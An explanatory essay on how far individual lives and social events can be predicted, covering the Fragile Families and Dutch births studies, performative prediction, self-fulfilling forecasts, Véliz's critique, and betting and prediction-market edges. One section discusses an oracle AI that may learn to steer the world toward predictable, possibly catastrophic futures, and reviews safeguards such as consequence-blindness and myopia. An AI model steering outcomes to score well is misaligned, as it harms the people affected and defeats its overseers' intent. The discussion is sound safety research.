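Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed, deliberately including children whose grades were much better or worse than the most accurate model had predicted. That model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term the survey asked about, he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out. A girl they call Bella did badly after her father died. Both changes came after the age-nine survey, the last one the models could use, so no question in it could have captured them.

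Better questions might have helped predict other children's grades. Lola's grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. She had a network of relatives and neighbours who looked after her while her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but the surveys had not measured that network. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, far below the predicted 2.71. At age nine, she had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

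People can easily find a reason for a bad year once it has happened, and other children may lose a parent without their grades falling. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The interviews also did not uncover a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

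Adding many more questions could make it harder to tell which answers matter. Even if every answer were yes or no, 12,942 questions would allow 2^12,942 combinations of answers, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018) describes a team that ended up with more than 20,000 variables for those same families. More questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, while more families would reduce only the learning error.

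### Whether richer records would help

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to how researchers talk about irreducible error, arguing that an error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of information and that better records or measurements may remove it. They reserve the term "aleatoric" for randomness that no possible information could remove, and point out that nobody can tell how much of today's error is of this kind. For example, a physicist with a high-speed camera might be able to predict some of the coin tosses in mid-air, in which case part of the 0.17 was due to missing information.

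Lundberg and colleagues say that irreducible error depends on the information available, so their disagreement with Yan and Rahal is about how much predictability to expect. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal for this kind of task, while Yan and Rahal think that life trajectories may one day be "trivial to predict". Yan and Rahal are right that a failed prediction can't prove that chance was responsible, but the failure to find the limit of predictability isn't evidence that it is far away either.

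National registers can be used to test this because they cover whole populations in great detail. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish records of jobs, income, addresses and medical diagnoses (*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, 2023). The model treats a life as a text, with each event as a sentence, and learns which events tend to follow which. In predicting which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years, it scored 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and beat the other methods by 11%. The researchers conclude that accurate individual predictions are possible, but a score of 0.41 is closer to chance than to perfect prediction.

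In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues report a harder comparison from the Netherlands. 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They could use a survey with few participants, and some teams could also use registers covering all of the roughly six million residents aged 18 to 45. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and is usually right about the people it picks.

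| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | About 4 million | 987 |
| Share of new parents that the best model found | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| Best F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 score | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

Part of the survey's lead comes from its larger share of new parents, which raises the F1 score. With this corrected, the survey model scored 0.63, too close to the other model's 0.59 to show a clear lead. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child. A simple model using only that answer scored 0.64.

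A version of life2vec and a language model trained on the registers both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method. Adding more people to the data helped little beyond about 100,000. Adding a different kind of information helped most. Among people with both survey and register records, adding the register model's forecast to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68.

The last row of the table comes from a simulation of chance in human reproduction. If two couples of the same age start trying on the same day, one may conceive in the first month and the other in the thirtieth. Some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. Sivak and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of everyone's age, relationship and intentions, and calculated how often these accidents would still make a prediction wrong. The best real models are much less accurate than these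 accidents alone would make them. Missing data may explain the gap, but so may kinds of chance that the simulation left out, such as a breakup or the loss of a job.

Better models may still improve predictions on other tasks. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that reads a person's recorded history up to a given point and predicts the next event and the age at which it happens. It got both right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. When the next event was death, it predicted death in 29.8% of cases, compared with 10.3% for the next-best model. It still got the event or the age wrong about two times out of three, even though the next event in a life is often soon, which makes this task easier in one respect than predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead.

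### From individuals to a society

Accuracy claims can mislead without a comparison. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, mentions that companies' predictions of individual behaviour seem to be right more than 90% of the time. In the Dutch registers, predicting "no child" for everybody would have been right 85% of the time. The best register model was right about 87% of the time, though it was meant to find the new parents, not to maximise accuracy.

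Helbing also claims that predicting 96% of individual decisions correctly does not guarantee a correct prediction of the collective outcome. The accuracy of the collective prediction depends on how the errors in the other 4% combine. In a two-candidate election with a million voters, such a model would be wrong about 40,000 of them. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side, they mostly cancel, and each candidate's predicted total will typically be wrong by about 200 votes. If all the errors favour one side, each total is wrong by 40,000 votes, enough to turn a predicted 52–48 victory into a 48–52 defeat.

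Helbing is mainly concerned with systems in which people react to each other, so that a single error can cause many more. In a well-known example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a hundred people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If a simulation records everyone correctly except the second person, whom it lists as needing two others instead of one, it will predict that only the first person riots, when in fact all hundred do.

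Helbing attributes the 96% figure to a preprint he wrote with M. Maes, and limits the claim to unstable systems. The figure therefore shows what can happen but not how often. In a stable system, he argues, small differences between individuals hardly affect the result, so there is no need to predict each person. Dense traffic is unstable. Above a critical density, jams form for no visible reason, and even someone who knew every driver's thoughts could not predict when. A simple model of traffic flow can still explain why jams form and how to prevent them.

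If this is right, detailed files on every citizen may improve forecasts of collective events less than their owner hopes. The files could still help the owner intervene. In Granovetter's square, a government that had identified the second person could prevent the riot by detaining that person, provided the arrest did not make anyone else more willing to join. But the government would have to identify the person correctly, and the evidence on twins and life outcomes suggests that predictions about individuals are the least reliable.

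Errors cancel well in many commercial uses. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model whose R² for single cascades was only about 0.34. Comparing average predictions with average outcomes raised the figure to about 0.98. An advertiser who pays a thousand users to post links could therefore predict the average result quite well without knowing which posts would succeed. Cantrell and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect. Measures that combined several survey answers, such as a scale of material hardship, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

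This only works if the errors are largely independent. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups made estimates while seeing noisy versions of each other's answers. The groups made smaller errors when the noise changed an answer separately for each reader than when everyone saw the same wrong number. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020) mentions financial bubbles and panic stampedes as disasters that can follow when people influence each other's judgement. A model that treats people as independent will be most misleading in these situations.

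### Wars and other rare events

Rare events are hard to predict even with good data, because there are few past examples to learn from. Suppose a new civil war starts in two of 200 countries in a typical year. Fifty years of data would then contain about 100 examples, from countries and decades that differ in many ways. The Dutch researchers had roughly 600,000 examples of new parents in their training data, all from one country and the same three years, and still found births hard to predict.

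Rarity also makes warnings unreliable. A system might warn of 90% of coming civil wars and raise a false alarm for only 5% of peaceful countries. In an average year it would give about 1.8 correct warnings and 9.9 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. That might be good enough for an aid agency deciding where to store food, but it would be a terrible basis for a pre-emptive attack.

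Checking the forecasts takes a long time. If one forecaster gives each of 20 countries a 1% chance of war per year and another gives each 2%, the first expects two wars in ten years and the second expects four. If three break out, nobody can say which forecaster was better. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the best evidence comes from predictions that researchers publish before the outcome. Their example is a 2021 study by Håvard Hegre and colleagues that compared nine years of published conflict forecasts with what happened.

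A conflict model can also look better than it is by predicting that existing wars will continue, which is often correct. A government gains much more from knowing that a peaceful country is about to collapse, but past conflict helps least in predicting that. A fair test would therefore score new wars separately and compare the system with a simple rule, as Cantrell and colleagues did for life outcomes.

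Helbing thinks that learning from past data is generally a poor way to predict sudden shifts in society. He also argues that people often miss such events because their attention is elsewhere. Governments overlooked the coming financial crisis while concentrating on terrorism, then overlooked the Arab Spring while concentrating on the crisis, although he believes that some existing data reflected both risks. An AI forecaster could help people notice such risks, since its owner can ask it about every country every day. It can also draw conclusions from reports that a president has postponed an election and moved troops into the capital, without needing a hundred matching cases. But two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, and good scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence that a forecaster could predict one.

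### What a data-rich actor could gain

A government or a very large company could combine records that researchers can't. The organisers of the Dutch challenge left out data on prescriptions, medical treatments and healthcare costs because it was too sensitive. A less scrupulous actor could include this data, along with private messages, purchases and phone locations.

The births study suggests that data revealing people's intentions would be especially valuable. When the researchers retrained two of the survey models without the answers about wanting a child, the scores dropped substantially, and the other survey answers did not make up the loss. A couple's messages might reveal that they want a child without anyone asking them, and a group chat could reveal a planned march. People may stop writing such things down if they know someone is reading, so the advantage would be greatest while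 the surveillance was secret.

Continuous records would also shorten the time between the latest information and the event being predicted. The models in the Fragile Families Challenge had no data on Bella after age nine, while an up-to-date register would have shown her father's death within days. That could have improved a forecast of her grades for the following term, though it would not have helped anyone predict at nine how she would be doing at 15. A government trying to stay in power may only need forecasts for the next week.

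Even with more data, the government would not know about accidents that have yet to happen. On Friday evening, it might know who intends to march the next day, which streets they will take and which of them have been buying gas masks. But it would not know that a frightened young policeman will open fire at noon, because he does not yet know this himself.

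## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts, either because they hear it or because somebody acts on it. Suppose a respected forecaster announces that a sound bank will fail by Friday. Like other banks, it has lent out most of its deposits. Customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank runs out of cash and fails on Thursday, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. A warning of heavy traffic on a bridge can be self-defeating, because drivers who hear it take another route and leave the bridge clear. Scoring forecasts only by whether they came true would credit the forecaster who caused the bank to fail and count the useful traffic warning as an error.

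### Finding a forecast that comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting is impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people react to any forecast published with authority, and their reactions change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the main reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can allow for these reactions.

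Suppose the delay on the bridge, in minutes, is 30 minus half the published forecast. If the traffic service forecasts no delay, everybody comes and waits half an hour. If it forecasts 30 minutes, enough drivers stay away to cut the delay to 15. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a delay of exactly 20. In general, if R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows a forecast of ŷ, the forecaster needs a value for which

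ŷ = R(ŷ)

At least one such value exists if forecasts and outcomes lie in the same limited range and R has no jumps. On a graph, R then starts on or above the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome and ends on or below it, so the two must meet.

But people's reactions can change abruptly. Suppose all the drivers use the same app and avoid the bridge whenever the forecast is above 10 minutes. A forecast of 10 minutes or less then leads to a 30-minute delay, and a higher one leads to no delay, so no forecast comes true. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can still be very nearly calibrated by choosing partly at random. The app could forecast slightly under 10 minutes on a random third of days and slightly over 10 on the rest. Every forecast would then be close to the average delay of 10 minutes, but the delay on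 any one day would be either 30 minutes or nothing, and the forecast wouldn't help a driver tell which. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests this way while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a different difficulty, because several of them may come true. Suppose a forecaster covers many similar banks, and the chance of a run after a published forecast of p is 3p² − 2p³. (The formula is invented, but it has the right shape, since a mild warning reassures people and a grave one frightens them.)

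| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who starts at 60% and keeps revising the figure to match what happened last time will publish 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, and end up close to 100%. One who starts at 40% will end up close to zero, even though the banks are equally sound in both cases.

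### Learning and steering

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, adapted this old problem to machine learning. A developer normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when somebody puts that model to use. The error that matters is then

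PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the model's error on a single case, such as the squared gap. They call this average the performative risk. One of their examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. It charges the risky ones a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default.

A model is *stable* if it has the smallest error on the data that it produces itself, so that retraining it on those data would change nothing. It is *optimal* if it has the smallest performative risk of all the available models. To show that these can differ, Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their numbers, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast:

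| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

A forecaster who starts at 70% and keeps retraining will move to 74%, then 74.8%, and settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point like this whenever outcomes react weakly enough to the model and the error function is well behaved. Yet the forecaster can get a better score by exaggerating and saying 83%.

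Brier designed his score to prevent dishonest forecasts, and it works for weather because a forecast of rain does not affect whether it rains. Here the forecast does affect the coin. The forecaster can push the coin's probability further from 50%, which reduces the part of the score that comes from chance, and this reduction is larger than the penalty for a slightly dishonest forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of improving a score. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, then

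PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on distribution D. They call the first term learning and the bracket steering. Suppose the forecaster moves from 75% to 83%. If the coin stayed as it was, the score would get worse, from 0.188 to 0.194. But the coin shifts towards heads, which takes off 0.011 and leaves 0.183.

### Measuring the power to steer

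How much an owner can gain by steering depends on how strongly people react. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this for a firm that runs an algorithm:

P = largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. For example, z could be the minutes a day someone spends on political videos. If the most effective change to the recommendations would shift that by six minutes for the average user, the firm's performative power over political viewing is six minutes.

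Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm's gain from steering cannot exceed a constant times its performative power, P. A firm with little performative power can therefore do little better than learn from the data it has. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Competition can reduce that power to zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes. Morgenstern had also noticed that a forecast influences events more when it has no competitors.

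The first practical measurement came from a dispute about Google. In 2017 the European Commission fined its parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its search results and given its own a prominent box. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much such changes matter, using a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the user saw them. The study collected about 57,000 clicks from 85 people over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut the share of searches in which people clicked it from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. Combining a one-place drop with adverts and shopping boxes, on searches where the boxes would normally appear, reduced the result's clicks by 66%.

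Whichever result was shown first got the most clicks, even when Google had ranked it second or third. A search engine that predicted users would click its top result would therefore have been right under several different rankings. Users' preferences still mattered, because the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were shown there.

The researchers had approached the participants personally or by email, so the sample may not be typical. However, the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The study also measured clicks, which are easy to change, so we shouldn't infer similar power over votes or beliefs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their rearrangements small partly because users are sensitive to worse results. An experiment on Bing, in the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a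 week for that reason.

### Being right by making people conform

Irreducible error, discussed in the previous section, limits an observer's predictions however good the model is. An owner with performative power may be able to reduce that error by making people more alike or leaving them fewer choices. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could make audience sizes easier to predict by rewarding creators for consistency. Steering people does not require much foresight, but it can still make forecasts more accurate. A ministry that imposes a curfew, for example, can accurately predict how many people will be on the streets.

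Carissa Véliz makes this the centre of her book *Prophecy* (2026). In her summary of the book, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she gives the extreme case of predicting where a person will be tomorrow by putting that person in jail. She holds that predictions about people become more accurate because somebody is determining what those people will do, and that being able to predict them is a sign of manipulation and tyranny. In her view, democracy requires elections whose winner nobody knows in advance.

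Véliz also argues that many predictions are commands in disguise. In a podcast interview with Lawfare (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz*, 2026), she gives the example of a financial agency that says a country will be in trouble, which causes the trouble by making investors flee. The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, the notes to another interview, adds that such a command works only if enough people obey it. Véliz therefore advises readers to ask who benefits if people believe a prediction, and she applies the question to technology executives who warn that AI may destroy humanity (*The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, 2026). The answer can reveal a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true.

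Véliz also writes that if nobody were trying to predict people's lives, there would be less interest in watching them, in a passage from the book quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. The births study fits this claim, since people's intentions were the most useful information there, and a government that wanted such information about everyone would have to watch them closely.

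Martin Cohen's review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), attacks Véliz's book on several points. Véliz says that statements about the future are never facts, and Cohen answers that some seem to be, such as "two plus two will equal four tomorrow." He also thinks she recommends withdrawing from the world, and objects that people who want to stop the bombing of civilians, or to protect a forest from its government, have to care about the future and about power. This objection is only partly fair, because in the Lawfare interview Véliz urges people to fight for justice even with a 1% chance of winning.

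Véliz's argument is weakest where it links accuracy to control, and neither objection concerns that link. In about a year, AI forecasters went from clearly losing to Metaculus's professionals to matching them. They became more accurate about politics even though they had no realistic way to influence the outcomes they were forecasting. A district that has elected the same party for fifty years is also easy to forecast, perhaps because its voters like that party. One of Véliz's own stories counts against that link too. Muhammad Ali predicted an easy victory over Joe Frazier in 1971, and in her account this drove Frazier to fight harder and win.

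Véliz's concern is with predictions about people, not with all prediction. She checks her weather app every day, praises the use of AI to find promising antibiotics that scientists then test, and encourages people to predict and prepare at the same time.

A narrower version of her thesis survives these objections. An owner's predictions about people may prove accurate because the owner understood them or because the owner influenced what they did, and the record of accuracy is the same in either case. Perdomo observes that someone who sees only a well-calibrated predictor's results may conclude that it has no influence and is "just a great predictor". To tell the difference, a regulator needs an experiment like the one on search results, or access to the owner's own experiments. Many platforms would be reluctant to give that access, and a security ministry would almost certainly refuse.

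### An AI that prefers predictable futures

A company or ministry that steers people to improve its forecasts does so deliberately, but some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system might do it without anyone intending it. This could happen even with an "oracle", a system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that developers who reward an oracle for accuracy may also be rewarding it for answers that make the world easier to predict.

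In the table of bank runs, forecasts of 0% and 100% both get a perfect score, so training an oracle only on its score does not favour the forecast that saves the banks. If one future were slightly easier to predict, training would favour the forecast that leads to it, however bad that future was. Rubi and Johannes note that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable futures may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence.

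For this to happen, the oracle would have to account for the effects of its answers, and enough people would have to act on them. Rubi and Johannes cannot say how likely the first condition is. If developers train the system on historical records, no case in the training data shows an answer changing the outcome it predicted. A system that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would therefore perform equally well in training and differ only once people started using them.

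The safest oracle would choose its answer without considering the answer's effects, a property that Rubi and Johannes call consequence-blindness. They think it unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to train for it. An older proposal is meant to approximate this property. Nobody sees the oracle's answers to a small, random share of questions until the predicted events are over, and developers train it only on those questions. Because nobody can act on these answers beforehand, they can't make themselves come true, so the oracle learns to predict what would happen without its answer.

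This would be slow, and the hidden answers could leak. An official who gets no answer about next month's bank failures will probably rephrase the question and act on the second answer, so the oracle's forecast still affects the outcome. A second oracle causes the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asking their own oracle about the price of computer chips. Each oracle's forecast assumes that nobody will read it but that people will read the other one, and the two forecasts can converge on the same self-fulfilling price.

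Another safeguard is to make the oracle myopic, so that it considers each question in isolation and does not choose today's answer to make tomorrow's questions easier. Rubi and Johannes think this is probably necessary and may already result from many training methods, but a myopic oracle could still choose between the two perfect scores in the bank example. *Joint scoring rules*, a paper listed in the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), proposes competition between forecasters. This might work because, if two forecasters are each rewarded according to how far their score beats the other's, neither gains from making the world more predictable, which improves both scores equally. The forecasters would have to actually compete, and copies of the same model might not.

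The worry is still theoretical, and it matters little for a system with a few hundred users who also read other forecasts. It becomes more serious if most investors or most governments consult the same system. Concentration would increase this danger even if the system's owner did not seek power.

### Whether secrecy helps

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which cannot. The government that simulates an arrest would keep its results private, so the organiser's supporters could not react to the forecast, but they could still react to the arrest. Similarly, the bank's risk scores affect borrowers through the interest rate, even if borrowers never see the scores. Secrecy prevents only reactions to the prediction itself, and a forecast that never affects what its owner does gives the owner little power.

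Secrecy makes even less difference to Karl Popper's argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. For example, a forecaster in 1930 could hardly have allowed for nuclear weapons without knowing about fission, which scientists discovered in 1938.

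Popper's argument is a good objection to a detailed timetable of the next century, but it does less to limit forecasts for the next week, when new knowledge seldom matters. Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a discovery without knowing its content, as people do when they bet on whether someone will prove a theorem this year. And the argument is about predicting one's own future knowledge. A company that has secretly invented a very cheap battery can foresee a shock to the oil market that its rivals can't. It still can't foresee its own next invention, but secrecy gives it a forecasting advantage over them.

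The economist Robert Lucas described another way in which knowledge can spoil a forecast. In 1976 he argued that a pattern in past data may disappear when a government uses it to make policy, because people change their behaviour in response. Perdomo treats the Lucas critique as part of the same problem as performative prediction. A simplified economy shows how it works. Suppose that

unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

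If everyone expects inflation of 2% and the government lets it rise to 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. A model trained on such episodes would predict that higher inflation reduces unemployment. But once people expect 4% inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation still at 4%. To lower unemployment again, the government would have to surprise people with inflation of 6%.

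Keeping the policy secret would prolong the surprise but not make it permanent, since people learn about inflation from prices in the shops. Likewise, if a government always arrests organisers on Fridays because its simulations favour Fridays, the organisers will eventually notice and stay away from home on Thursday nights. The search experiment suggests that an owner can exploit a pattern for much longer when people don't notice it or don't care. People kept clicking the first result, apparently without noticing that the order had changed, and they had little to gain from changing the habit.

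### Opponents who choose at random

Some people have a strong reason to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, a predictor and an opponent each show heads or tails. The predictor wins £1 if the coins match and loses £1 if they differ. If the opponent always tosses the coin, the predictor wins half the time whatever it does, so its average gain is zero. Even a perfect model of the opponent's mind doesn't help, because the choice no longer depends on it. If the opponent chooses without tossing and shows heads 60% of the time, a predictor that knows this can gain 20p a round on average by always showing heads. Most people who try to be random without a coin or dice fall into patterns.

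When options differ in value, the best odds for choosing between them are uneven. Suppose a protest would draw 6,000 people in the main square and 3,000 in a smaller one, and the police can close only one of them. If the organisers use dice to pick the main square a third of the time, the average turnout is 2,000 whichever square the police close. A better prediction system could not reduce that average unless it had access to the result of the roll. The police still keep turnout well below 6,000, because randomising removes only the advantage they get from prediction, not their ability to close a square.

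Randomising works just as well against a secret system, because the organisers only need to suspect that it exists, not know what it predicted. People who think nobody is predicting them have no reason to randomise, which may be the main benefit of secrecy to the system's owner. Many choices would also be too disruptive to randomise, such as where a family lives each week.

A mathematical limit applies when both sides have prediction systems. The physicist David Wolpert proved in 2008 that no two devices can both correctly answer every yes-or-no question about each other's answers. Suppose system A must predict whether B will answer "yes", and B must predict whether A will answer "no". As in matching pennies, A is right if their answers match and B is right if they differ, so one of them is always wrong.

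Wolpert's result holds for any amount of computing power and under any laws of physics, provided that the choice of question for one device does not restrict the choice for the other. Hiding each side's answers from the other does not remove the limit. But the theorem rules out only perfect mutual prediction. Two states could both forecast the harvest perfectly, and each could usually be right about the other's next move. If only one side has a system, the theorem sets no limit on how well that side can predict the other. The theorem would therefore not protect the organiser in the invented case, though using dice to make decisions still would.

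## How an advantage in prediction becomes power, and whether a few can keep it

Choosing at random protects people from a better forecaster only in decisions they are willing to leave to chance. In other decisions, the forecaster can gain at their expense. Even a small advantage is very valuable to someone who can use it repeatedly, and its value is easiest to calculate in betting.

### How a small edge compounds

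Suppose someone places even-money bets, which either double the stake or lose it, and has a 55% chance of winning each one. Staking everything each time would soon lead to ruin, while staking £1 each time would waste the edge. The Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a contract that costs q and pays 1 if an event with probability p happens, the best share of wealth to stake is

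f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

An even-money bet amounts to a contract that costs 0.50, so f is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. Each win then multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.1 and each loss multiplies it by 0.9. The average growth per bet, in the natural logarithm of wealth, is

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005

Over 1,000 independent bets this adds up to about 5, and e⁵ is about 150, so a typical bettor ends up with about 150 times the starting money. Bad luck would still leave about 6% of such bettors with less than they started with.

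The bettor also has to know how large the edge is. If the true chance of winning is 52% but the bettor believes it is 55% and so stakes 10% of the money each time, a typical bettor will have lost almost two thirds of the money after 1,000 bets. Staking 4%, the right amount for a 52% chance, would have roughly doubled the money.

### Why trading profits run out

By his own account in Astral Codex Ten, the founder of a forecasting start-up used his AI to turn $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. That would be a 57,000-fold gain, about what 2,200 of the bets above would typically produce. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, asked whether he could do it again in the next seven months, which would have made him more than $110 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and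 others with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

A trader's own orders also limit the profit, because they move the price. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, the true chance is 55%, and every 1,000 contracts the trader buys push the price up by a cent. The trader should stop after 5,000 contracts, when the price reaches 55 cents, and can expect to make $125. Even a trader with a billion dollars can expect no more than that. Once a trader's wealth outgrows the market, profits stop compounding and depend on how many mispriced contracts there are.

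Kalshi is now a large prediction market and has overtaken its rival Polymarket (Hinchliffe, 2026, *How Luana Lopes Lara built Kalshi into a $40 billion prediction market*). It handled nearly $5 billion of trading in a single weekend, but 61% of that was combination bets, which pay out only if several predictions are all correct (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). A company that is good at forecasting wars and elections may be able to win little of this money.

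Accurate forecasts don't automatically produce profit, either. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026. Each model lost between 16% and 31% of its money. On Polymarket, where the models could search for their own markets, they lost an average of 1.1% over a shorter period. The models had simple tools and have since been replaced by newer ones, so this is weak evidence about specialised forecasters.

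A forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three possible outcomes, whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. Market prices imply chances of 80%, 10% and 10%, while the forecaster predicts 64%, 32% and 4%, which earns a slightly better Brier score. Someone who bet on those forecasts using the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets that assumes the forecast is correct, would lose 28% of their money on average. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research arm, prove that buying in proportion to the gap between forecast and price avoids this problem, provided that the forecaster is more accurate than the market and the market is large enough to absorb the orders.

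Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, thinks that most AI systems making money on Polymarket don't forecast better than the market. In a video interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says they mostly earn a margin by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, exploit price differences, or react to news before anyone else. His company claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%. A real edge would last much longer in the stock market than on Polymarket because the stock market is so large, but Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the result could be luck.

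Even a trader who kept winning would gain only money. Money can pay for lobbyists, newspapers and data centres, but many other people and governments have it too.

### Gambles that cannot be repeated

The bettor gets rich because each loss is small and there are many more bets. A government considering an invasion of its neighbour can't limit its possible loss in the same way. If a better prediction system finds a moment when the chance of success is 55% instead of 50%, the invasion still has a 45% chance of failing. A ruler who staked everything on ten such gambles would have about a 0.25% chance of surviving them all (0.55¹⁰), compared with 0.1% at even odds.

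Prediction helps much more if it can separate good opportunities from bad ones. Suppose half of all opportunities have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. A ruler who can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of success each time, while one who can tell them apart can wait for those with an 80% chance. But telling them apart takes far more than five percentage points of extra accuracy, and the ruler needs that accuracy on rare events, where it is hardest to check.

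A ministry that decides every day where to send its police or tax inspectors is more like the bettor, because it makes thousands of small decisions, learns from the results, and can survive being wrong about any one of them. Small improvements in forecasting would probably strengthen a government more through such routine work than through a single brilliant decision.

### Strategy and bargaining

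Simulation gives states a new way to try to predict what their rivals will do. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) uses synthetic respondents to repeat three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. One concerns reactive devaluation, people's tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The synthetic respondents matched the human results in all three experiments on individuals. When people decided in groups, the simulated effects were in the same direction as the real ones in five of six comparisons.

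Coin tosses would predict the directions at least that well about 11% of the time. The original experiments also date from 2022, so the models may have learned the results in training. A foreign ministry also wants to know what a particular cabinet will do, and an average tendency helps only a little with that.

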